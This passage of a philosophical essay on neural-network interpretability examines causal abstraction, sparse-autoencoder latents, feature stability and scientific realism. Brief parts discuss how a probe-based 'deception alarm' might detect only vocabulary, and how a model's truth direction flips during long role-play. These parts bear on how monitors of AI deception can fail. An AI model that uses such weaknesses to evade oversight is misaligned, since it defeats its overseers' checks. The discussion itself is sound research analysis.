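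In their own reply, they first concede that an unrestricted map is enough for *implementation*, because anyone who had the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they say that a true claim of implementation is not always a good explanation. We see only a sample of what a system does, and we usually want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. A map that stores an answer for each known case doesn't help us make those predictions.

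They illustrate this with a child who has to say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match in the sense above. If the child compares each pair and then compares the two verdicts, we should expect her to succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. Now consider a system that compares the first pair but works out the final answer from all four objects in one step. No part of it records whether the second pair is equal. We can still define a variable that does, because the second pair is equal exactly when the first verdict agrees with the final answer. But to intervene on the variables of this description, we would have to rewrite how parts of the system compute, not just overwrite their values. Geiger and colleagues accept this as an implementation, but they don't think it explains much, since it gives us no reason to expect success with arrows.

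Geiger and colleagues think a map supports a good explanation if it picks out states that are native to the way the system works, so that new inputs reach the same variables. This partly justifies linear maps, because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. They also cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and could predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. But they don't treat linearity as a general requirement. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, encoding each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but they expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system.

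This seems to be the right kind of restriction, since the flexible maps failed on unfamiliar names. But they also generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so the failure counts against them only if we decide that an explanation of this behaviour should cover any name. That decision is part of choosing what to explain, and we can't derive it from a theorem about maps.

### Several readings of one small network

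Even very simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation. Consider a network for exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The first neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2. On one reading, it computes OR (any value above 0 counts as true), the second neuron computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". On another, the first neuron already computes XOR (only the value 1 counts as true), and the output copies it. Both readings fit all four inputs, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. If we copy h₁ = 2 from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), then y = 2, which counts as true because it is above zero. The first reading predicts a true output and the second a false one, so the first is right.

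Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguities systematically. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR and kept them so small, in one case two hidden layers of three neurons, that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They followed both of the usual strategies. In one, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. In the other, they start with an algorithm and search for a place in the network that matches it under interventions. Neither gave a unique answer:

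| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit that reproduces the behaviour | Several circuits without any errors |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | Several consistent readings |
| The algorithm that matches under interventions | Several algorithms with perfect accuracy |
| The place where a given algorithm is located | Several sets of neurons with perfect accuracy |

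These explanations compete because Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the standards for explaining it. The maps only assigned neurons' activations to 0 or 1, so the ambiguity did not come from complicated translations. It resembles the disagreement between dictionaries, but it concerns whole algorithms. Weak experiments don't fully explain the ambiguity either, because some of the rivals passed every interchange intervention in the test. A larger network trained on richer data may allow fewer rival explanations, but nobody can list all the candidates to check.

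Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish. A new kind of experiment may distinguish them later. For example, two iron filings can look and weigh the same, but a test with a magnet can show that only one is magnetised.

It may also be possible to show that two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a measure of this based on how similar the networks' activations are up to a linear transformation. Sun and Toneva checked the measure on networks with known, hand-written algorithms. They used 100 variants of each of six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, for deciding whether a list of ten numbers was a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 10. Networks with the same algorithm scored high,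 pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The measure could have failed this check, so passing it makes the measure more credible when Sun and Toneva apply it to language models. Using it still means assuming that linear similarity is the kind that matters.

### Latents in a network that has learned nothing

SAEs need a similar check, because researchers often argue that a latent is real by showing that people or language models can describe it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, another kept the trained embeddings and randomised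 the rest, and a third used the model's weights from before training. As a negative control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated that latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also often similar for trained and randomised models.

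A random network can produce describable latents because the text already has structure. With fixed embeddings, "coffee" always enters the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Az, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WA)z, a sum with the same coefficients but new directions. An SAE may be able to recover this sum whether or not W was trained. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they left open which effect matters more.

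One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent that responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese is harder to explain as a leftover of the input than one that responds only to the token "coffee". Adam Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight's attack on two pieces at once, don't correspond to anything as simple as a rare word in the input.

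Heap and colleagues' result implies that a high average score for descriptions doesn't show that the latents come from anything the network has learned. Such a score therefore lends little support to claim (b), that the network computes with them. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

### Latents that are almost always active

A control can also support the claim that a latent is real. SAE training encourages latents to activate rarely, yet some activate on a large share of tokens. Researchers suspected that these dense latents were by-products of the training procedure. To test this, researchers removed from the activations the subspace that the dense latents span, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If the procedure created dense latents whatever the data, new ones should have appeared. Instead, the removal suppressed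 dense latents in the new SAE, so they seem to reflect something in the activations themselves.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A standard latent cannot have a negative activation, so an SAE needs two of them to describe a quantity that varies both ways along a single line. The SAE therefore creates the split into two latents, although the line itself is in the model's activations. Some dense latents track a token's position, others track its part of speech, and others help regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. The last kind is the best candidate for something the model uses. The retraining experiment alone can't show that the model uses a latent, because a random network's activations also have structure that survives retraining.

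### Counting the translation and adding a baseline

These results call for two changes to the indispensability test. First, the comparison of explanations in step 4 should count the translation as part of the explanation, or in Dennett's terms, part of the message. For the algorithm with m, the translation is a single line stating that h₁ stands for m. The rival's translation needs an entry for each of 24 combinations that never occur, and would need many more for a larger task. The rival is then less simple, although both are perfectly accurate.

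There is no agreement on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who used probes faced the same problem and never settled it. Some measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others measured the length of its description. But we don't need an exact rule to reject a translation that contains the answers. Gurnee and colleagues' translation in the spider and ant experiment did not contain them, because it came from unrelated text.

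The second change is to apply the same method, with the same freedom, to a baseline network and count only the difference as evidence. For the network that adds on a circle, the baseline can be the same network early in training. It came to depend on the five frequencies only as it trained, so the explanation would have failed at the start. A latent supported only by a good description has not met this standard.

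A latent that fails to beat the baseline may still be real. A trained model may well use the fact that the current token is "coffee", even though a random network carries the same information. An intervention could test whether the trained model uses it.

The company that wants a deception alarm could run this control cheaply. It would randomise the weights of a copy of its model, find a deception direction there by the same method, and measure how well that direction identifies the deceptive texts in its tests. If the copy did nearly as well as the real model, the company would have no reason from these tests to think that its alarm detects more than the texts' vocabulary, since a network with random weights still preserves most of the information about which words a text contains. If the copy did much worse, the alarm would depend on something the model had learned, though that might still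 be deception as a topic.

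## Are features stable enough to count as entities?

A direction that a trained network uses and a random network lacks could still be peculiar to that network, those inputs and that point in training. Scientists can study electrons, by contrast, in many settings. J. J. Thomson measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in 1897 from the way cathode rays bend, and Robert Millikan later measured the charge itself from the motion of oil drops. Chemists use the same particle to explain why atoms bond, and engineers to explain why wires carry current. Geneticists first inferred that genes existed from the proportions of traits among offspring, and can now read their sequences. Biologists can recognise a species by its anatomy, its DNA or which animals breed together.

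Indispensability is informative about posits like these because removing one would damage many explanations, and because researchers keep finding it with methods that have different weaknesses. If only one explanation uses a posit and only one method can detect it, the explanation may need it because of a quirk in the method. So it matters whether researchers can find the same feature again.

### Kinds that tolerate exceptions

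Philosophers call groupings such as electrons and tigers natural kinds, because the groupings seem to exist whether or not anyone finds them convenient. On a strict view, the members of a kind share an essence, such as the 79 protons that make an atom gold. Species don't fit this view, since a tiger can be white or have three legs. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. For tigers, the mechanism includes common descent and interbreeding. A kind can persist even if some individuals lack some of the properties and the cluster gradually changes.

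Boyd's view is more promising for features. The cluster for a bridge feature would include the texts that activate it, its effects on the output and its relations to other features, such as one for San Francisco. The mechanism would be training, which puts similar pressure on any network that has to predict similar text. The feature could then move somewhat and still be the same feature. It would not be a kind if these properties stopped occurring together, so that we could no longer infer what it does from the texts that activate it.

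### Over the course of training

The simplest way to look for a feature earlier in training is to fit a dictionary to the finished network and apply it to earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the network). *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this test on Pythia-160M's unembedding, the table of weights that turns the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. The dictionary reconstructed the final table well but failed on the early ones. The researchers also fitted a separate dictionary to each of 32 checkpoints. These dictionaries could reconstruct their own tables, but they needed far more active entries, and nothing linked an entry in one dictionary to an entry in the next. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the same design for activations, with a separate SAE of 32,768 latents at each of six checkpoints between step 10 and step 988,240. Following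 a feature through such a series requires matching the latents afterwards.

The failure on early checkpoints doesn't show that the features were absent, because a network could keep a variable while its direction moves. Crosscoders allow for this. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of latent activations for several versions of a network but has a separate dictionary for each version. On a given text, a latent has a single activation u, which adds u·d₁ to the reconstruction of the first version and u·d₂ to that of the second. To decide which versions have the feature, researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors:

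R = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A score near 1 means that only the first version has the feature, near 0 that only the second does, and near ½ that both do. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies such a score to checkpoints from pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It also estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct answer.

The score ignores direction. If d₁ is (1, 0) and d₂ is (0, 1), then R is ½ and the latent counts as shared, even though its two vectors are at right angles. The two versions share a pattern of activation over texts, and the crosscoder partly imposes this pattern by using one list of activations for both. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. On Boyd's view,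 a latent that has changed direction can still be the same feature, but only if its effects have also lasted. The estimates of its contribution to the answer are therefore better evidence of persistence than R is.

The network that adds on a circle is a clearer case. Researchers intervened on it throughout training and found that it came to depend on the same five frequencies, but they knew what to look for because they had already worked out the finished algorithm.

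### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, for instance to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. A crosscoder can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) passes each version's activations through a separate encoder and averages the two results to determine which latents are active. It then uses R to sort the latents into those shared by both versions and those specific to the original model.

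This method can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature's vector has length 0.1 in the original model, which uses it weakly, and length 1 in the fine-tuned model, which uses it strongly. R is then about 0.09. A training penalty on vector length may shrink the weaker vector to zero, and the feature will seem to have come from fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) relates crosscoder comparisons of models to a broader finding that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities and creates few new ones. It also cites evidence that a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of the original.

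This makes it likely that most features survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the evidence is indirect. A model can keep a capability while reorganising the variables behind it, and a small change in weights can have a large effect on one rarely used direction. To rely on a particular latent after fine-tuning, a researcher would still have to repeat the interventions that supported it before.

### One direction over a long conversation

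A direction can also stay where it is and come to indicate something else. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3, a Google model, in its version with 27 billion parameters. They assembled yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", gave the model each question with each possible answer, and recorded the activation vector at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a probe for factuality on 90% of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. The probe gives an answer a to a question q a score φ(q, a), and the margin for the question is

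φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)

If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the margin is 5. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answer higher. The researchers summed the margins over all the questions in a set.

The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The total margin on the test questions then became negative. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new probe had to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones in both cases.

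The researchers used this better probe to replay two conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for basic science questions, but it turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences). The results differed little whether Gemma had produced the conversation itself or the researchers had pasted in another model's words. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

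One explanation is that the direction may have always represented what the character the model is playing would accept, rather than truth. A character can believe in chakras and still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The variable would then be stable but mislabeled, as with the coffee latent that responded to "coffin". Lampinen and colleagues also suspect that the model is playing a role. But they found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so anyone who defends a stable variable also has to explain why its effects change.

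The result also concerns sparse autoencoders, because researchers who label a latent once and use the label everywhere assume that the latent's meaning is constant. Circuits have a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test inputs, but the circuit was unreliable on another kind of input. A company that calibrated a deception alarm on short prompts would not know what the alarm measures after fifty turns of role-play without testing it there.

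### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can compare two separately trained networks by checking which inputs each network represents similarly. One measure of similarity is the dot product of the two inputs' activation vectors, f(x)·f(y). Researchers can't compare the networks direction by direction, because the networks' axes don't correspond and often differ in number.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's comparison of the things we perceive to shadows of an ideal reality. One argument for the hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that have to perform more tasks have less room to differ. Another is that larger networks are more likely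 to reach the best representation, if there is one.

They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that performed better on a set of visual tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 nearest pictures according to the vision model and the 10 nearest captions according to the language model, and counted how many items the two lists shared. The lists overlapped more for language models that were better at predicting text.

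Huh and colleagues also cite evidence about parts of networks. Lenc and Vedaldi had joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with a simple learned conversion between them. The combined network still worked, and it worked better when the join was in the early layers. Detectors for edges at a particular angle are common in artificial vision networks and also occur in biological ones. They are perhaps the best candidates for natural kinds among features, because they recur in very different systems and we can explain why they do. They recur because edges are useful for nearly any visual task.

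### What the re-tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why similarity scores can rise even when the networks are no more similar. Several standard measures give higher scores to networks with more neurons per layer, even if their activations are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

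They corrected the score by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculating the score, including the choice of the best layers, and repeating this many times. They set the corrected score to zero unless the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. They then examined how closely each measure correlated with the language models' ability across 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging only on which inputs are close to which, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

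Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this is too generous. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, less than one common neighbour for every ten pictures. The vision model tended to pick cars in the same pose, while the language model picked captions about the same make of car. When they instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection as it grew, agreement stayed the same. The two models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

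They also repeated the original comparison using newer language models. Agreement with vision models no longer rose with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it still rose somewhat with scores on tests closer to predicting text.

Agreement between networks of the same type matters more for features in language models, and it was high. Pairs of models that both processed pictures, or both processed text, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the enlarged collections. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ranked the similarities among captions of pictures from the same category, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

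However, none of these measures can identify an individual feature. If we rotate all of a network's activation vectors together, all dot products and distances stay the same, so perfect agreement between two networks doesn't favor any particular set of axes. The measures also don't settle what a network represents. Landau and Keren object that the evidence is compatible with the much weaker claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

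### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

Two networks could arrange their inputs similarly and still compute with them in different ways. The measure that Sun and Toneva proposed is closer to what an explanation needs, because it concerns the algorithm a network uses for a particular task. It works as follows:

1. For each of the two networks, find the components that make no difference to the task and alter them. This produces variants that should still use the same algorithm.
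2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Score 1 if the first two have more similar activations, allowing for a linear conversion, and 0 if they don't.
3. Do the same with the networks' roles exchanged, and add the scores.
4. Repeat this many times and take the average total, T. The final measure is 1 − |T − 1|.

If the networks use different algorithms, variants of the same network should always be more similar than variants of different networks, so T is 2 and the measure is 0. If they use the same algorithm, this should be true only about half the time, so T is 1 and the measure is 1.

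Sun and Toneva applied this measure to GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found by hand that the two smaller GPT-2 models use one circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes use another. The results matched this grouping, with averages of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not explain some exceptions, such as an unexpectedly high value between one of the smaller Pythia models and the medium-sized GPT-2.

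They also used the measure to test whether the same mechanism is part of several explanations. They compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. The measure was 0.48 over all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions, but significantly higher for closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation, where grammar matters more.

The method depends on researchers correctly identifying which components don't matter, since otherwise the variants may not share an algorithm. It also doesn't show why the members of a family agree. Models in a family share much of their design, which could lead them to the same algorithm for reasons that don't apply to other models. That would fit Boyd's account, with the model family as the equivalent of a biological lineage. The circuit would then be a kind only within that family, and a researcher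 could not assume that a new model from another company contains it.

### Committing to the structure

If individual features vary from network to network while the relations among them persist, perhaps we should believe only in the relations. There is a precedent in the philosophy of science. In the nineteenth century, Fresnel derived equations for the reflection of light by treating it as a vibration in a substance called the ether. Maxwell's theory later kept the equations, and physicists eventually gave up the ether. John Worrall argued in 1989 that this is typical, and that we should be realists about the structure of successful theories and not about the entities they mention, a view called structural realism. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) defines structural realism as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them.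 It distinguishes this from three other positions. Structural idealists think that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. Eliminative structuralists think that only structures exist and that entities are just points where relations meet. Non-eliminative structuralists accept entities but define them by their place in a structure. Culcu classified five papers on machine learning and counted three as idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as structural realist, though five papers classified by one person are weak evidence about the field.

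You, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for a structural view of networks in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They returned to the 204 pairs of models to test whether agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they linked the two closest items, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that was already connected, until a tree of 1,023 links connected all 1,024 items. Models agreed on these links far more than chance would allow, so the convergence extends beyond small neighbourhoods. More capable models generally agreed more, and both results held after Gröger and colleagues' correction.

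You and colleagues then required the models to agree on the lengths of the links as well. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log(l₁/l₂)|/τ), where l₁ and l₂ are its lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the requirement stricter:

| τ | Weight of a link if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement that remains | Tree agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
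| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable because the last row requires almost exact equality. The more informative result is that the advantage of capable models also shrank as the requirement became stricter. Models seem to converge on which items are related, but much less on the exact distances between them. However, You and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the earlier studies, so Koepke and colleagues' objection that such a small collection can show only broad categories applies to these results too.

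The standard objection to structural realism is that we can find any structure we like in any collection with enough members. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we can learn only about the structure of the world from science. Suppose we say that some four things stand in some relation that forms a chain. Any four stones satisfy this, because we can list them and call two stones related if they are adjacent in the list. The claim therefore implies only that there are at least four things. In the same way, we can make any vision model and any language model share a structure perfectly by calling two captions related whenever the vision model puts their pictures close together.

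The studies of convergence avoid Newman's objection by choosing the relation in advance. They count two items as related if their activation vectors are close, and the agreement largely disappears when the researchers shuffle the captions, so the claim could have been false. But this works only because we have added to the structure a view about which relations count. If we stretched a network's activations a hundredfold along one axis and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate, the output would stay the same, but many items would have new neighbours. A structural realist about networks therefore needs a reason to think that closeness matters to the computation, and the evidence for that would again have to come from interventions.

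It is reasonable to treat a structure as real when it is specific and the network uses it. The circle in networks that do modular addition meets this standard, even though the networks may combine the positions on it differently. The structure shared by picture and caption models does not meet it yet, because it consists of relations among inputs, and no one has shown which part of it either model uses.

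### A scar is real but not a kind

All four kinds of stability concern whether a feature recurs or lasts, but a thing can exist without recurring. A scar on a dog's leg may explain why the dog limps, even if no other dog has a scar like it. A feature found in only one network can be real in the same way.

Other networks that learn the same sums from different starting weights often settle on frequencies other than these five, so frequency 14, like the scar, is not general. But we need it to explain why this network gets its answers right, and removing it measurably harms the network's performance. The use of a few frequencies on a circle does recur across networks, which makes it more like a species.

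To show that a particular thing exists in a network, researchers need to find it there by more than one method and on more than one set of inputs, but they don't need to find it in a second network. Within one model, some latents reappear in nearly every dictionary, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six simple statistics from a single training run can help to predict which ones will. There is less evidence for a latent that appears in only one dictionary than for a scar on one dog, which anyone who examines the dog can find.

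A scar also belongs to a kind, because we know how scars form and what they generally do. Similarly, a circuit that stores one obscure quotation may exist in only one model and still belong to the common kind of circuit that stores a memorised passage. A feature or circuit can therefore be unique under a narrow description and typical under a broader one, so a researcher who calls a feature universal has to say which description they mean.

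The difference matters most for what we can infer about other networks. Much interpretability research uses small open models because they are cheap to study, and researchers hope the findings will apply to larger ones. That hope is reasonable for kinds but not for scars. Sun and Toneva's results on the indirect-object task suggest that researchers could learn about the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model by studying the 160-million-parameter one, but would learn little about GPT-2.

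## Does explanatory success justify belief in features, or only their use?

Suppose a direction v in some model has passed every test so far. The best explanation of the model's behaviour gets worse without v, and swapping its value has the effects researchers predicted. A random network has nothing comparable, several kinds of dictionary contain v, and v behaves the same way after fifty turns of conversation. Scientific realists would say we should now believe the model has a variable that v measures. Their opponents would say we have good reason to use v, but not to believe anything further about it.

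### The no-miracles argument

The best-known argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". For example, satellite navigation depends on corrections that engineers calculate from relativity. If relativity were badly wrong, the success of these corrections would be an astonishing coincidence. So relativity is probably close to the truth, and the things it posits probably exist.

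In this form, the argument ignores how rare true theories may be to begin with. This mistake, the base-rate fallacy, is the main weakness that *The probabilistic no-miracle argument* (Dieks, 2024) discusses. Suppose that scientists devise 1,000 theories, of which 10 are approximately true, and that 90% of the true theories and 10% of the false ones succeed. Then 9 true theories and 99 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has only a one in twelve chance of being true.

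Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann avoid the fallacy by also considering how many of a field's theories succeed. With the same two rates, if half of a field's theories succeed, half must be true, and 90% of the successful ones are true. In *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, Sprenger (2015) likewise finds that the argument's force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are.

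Nobody has the necessary counts for interpretability. The closest figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If we treat that as the success rate and keep the other numbers, about two-thirds of the successful explanations are true. If false explanations succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the share falls to about a quarter. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often false explanations succeed, which researchers try to find out by running the same method on a random network.

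### An explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Putnam's argument to interpretability. They start from what they call the Explanatory View, on which a network's internal workings already contain an implicit explanation of its answers, and researchers can extract it. The more usual view treats a network as an oracle that gives answers without reasons, so if it recommends a stock, we can go only by its track record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of the implicit explanation the *ur-explanation*. It explains the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the structures the network has learned.

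Their argument applies Putnam's reasoning once to the network and once to the researcher's explanation of it:

1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about inputs they have not seen.
2. This would be a miracle if their representations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to things and regularities in the world.
3. So networks contain representations of the world, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
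4. Suppose a researcher's explanation E accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations it mentions meet Harding's conditions for representation.
5. This would be a miracle if E did not roughly correspond to the ur-explanation.
6. So E is probably close to the ur-explanation, and we should believe in the features it names.

The last two steps assume that the network has only one ur-explanation. Suppose it has two, one in terms of trees and sidewalks and another that adds sidewalktrees. Even if E predicted the activations perfectly because it matched the second, we would have no reason to prefer its features to those of the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they argue for uniqueness in an appendix, but there they only assert it, in one sentence.

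They could make the ur-explanation unique by identifying it with the complete record of the network's arithmetic, since each input has only one such record. But they regard that record as a trivial explanation, and it names no features. If the ur-explanation is a shorter account in terms of features, the experiments on dictionaries don't settle whether it is unique, and Méloux and colleagues found small networks with several explanations that fit equally well.

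The argument doesn't need a unique ur-explanation if we believe only in what all the ur-explanations share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example suggests this more modest conclusion. They cite Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as one that might count as faithful at every layer. Later researchers dispute part of that account but keep the circle and the small set of frequencies. The original account's accuracy was good evidence for part of it, but nobody could tell from that accuracy which part would last.

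### Whether a network's success would be a miracle

Philosophers have discussed the first half of the argument, about the network itself, more than the second. In 2024 Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argued that the no-miracles argument supports accurate representations in successful AI systems about as well as it supports the truth of successful theories. They did not claim that it is sound in either case. In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel use a new version of the argument to defend the weaker conclusion that predictive success is evidence for "quasi-representations", internal states that would count as representations if they were also *about* something. One of their examples is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather.

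This conclusion is easier to defend, but it does not establish claim (c), that a direction represents something in the world. It also concerns the system as a whole. GraphCast's accuracy may show that something inside it corresponds to the weather, but not which direction does.

Pizzochero and Ratti doubt that the success is surprising enough to support even this. They trained a small network to detect breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. It scored 0.98 on new slides from that hospital, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital that prepares its tissue differently. They then measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the network's representation of each image from the second hospital and its representations of the ten most similar training images. The median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified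 correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong, so it did best on images that resembled its training data. They also found that when a protein model with 650 million parameters answered correctly about newly catalogued proteins, the inputs were fairly close to its training data.

They conclude that the argument faces a dilemma. If success means predictions unlike anything the network was trained to get right, networks almost never achieve it. If it only means correct answers on new inputs, then training explains the success, and there is no miracle. Bas van Fraassen had similarly said that the success of scientific theories should surprise us no more than surviving species' ability to cope with their predators, because in both cases the failures have disappeared.

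Realists usually reply that selection explains why we have successful theories but not what makes any one of them succeed. An entrance exam explains why everyone in a class can read, but not how any particular pupil does it. This seems right, and interpretability researchers are trying to answer the second kind of question. Pizzochero and Ratti's distinction still matters for judging a researcher's explanation. If someone trained a translation until it matched the results of swaps, its success on those swaps needs no further explanation. The "spider" vector came from unrelated text, so its success is much better evidence.

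### Accepting an explanation without believing it

According to constructive empiricism, van Fraassen's alternative to realism, science aims only at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are all true. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit oneself to working with it. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons and use it to design experiments and explain results while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

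Van Fraassen calls something observable if people could perceive it unaided from the right place. Jupiter's moons count because an astronaut could see them from close by, but electrons don't. Taken literally, this definition would make a neural network's activations unobservable, because nobody can see the electric charges that store them on a chip. Yet researchers can read each activation exactly, and anyone with enough time and paper could recalculate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye.

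It would be more useful to distinguish what researchers can read or test from what no reading or test could settle. They can read every activation, calculate v·x and observe the effect of any intervention they choose. But if two descriptions agree about all those results, the results cannot settle which one describes the network's real features. They may also not settle what v represents, if that depends on the network's history.

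If the line is drawn there, an empiricist can believe much of claim (b), that the network computes with v. If (b) means that later layers respond to v·x separately from other quantities, interventions can show it. She would suspend judgment only where competing descriptions do equally well, as the two dictionaries for the days of the week do. She would also believe more than anyone has checked, because empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed. Accepting an explanation of a model therefore means believing that it holds for every input in its scope.

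### When all the candidates are bad

Van Fraassen also objects to inference to the best explanation, because the best explanation we have may be the best of a bad lot. To believe it, we need a reason to think the truth is probably among the candidates we have considered, and comparing them with one another can't give us that reason.

In research on multiplication modulo a prime, the early comparisons left out the best explanation. Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks for which they could list every explanation of certain kinds, so no explanation of those kinds could be missing.

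Large models may make the problem worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a model depends on it but people could never understand it. If a model uses many alien concepts, no researcher could propose the true explanation. They therefore state a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak version is that people can understand most of what matters to the behaviour of such a system. They say interpretability needs some version of this principle, but acknowledge that they don't argue for it.

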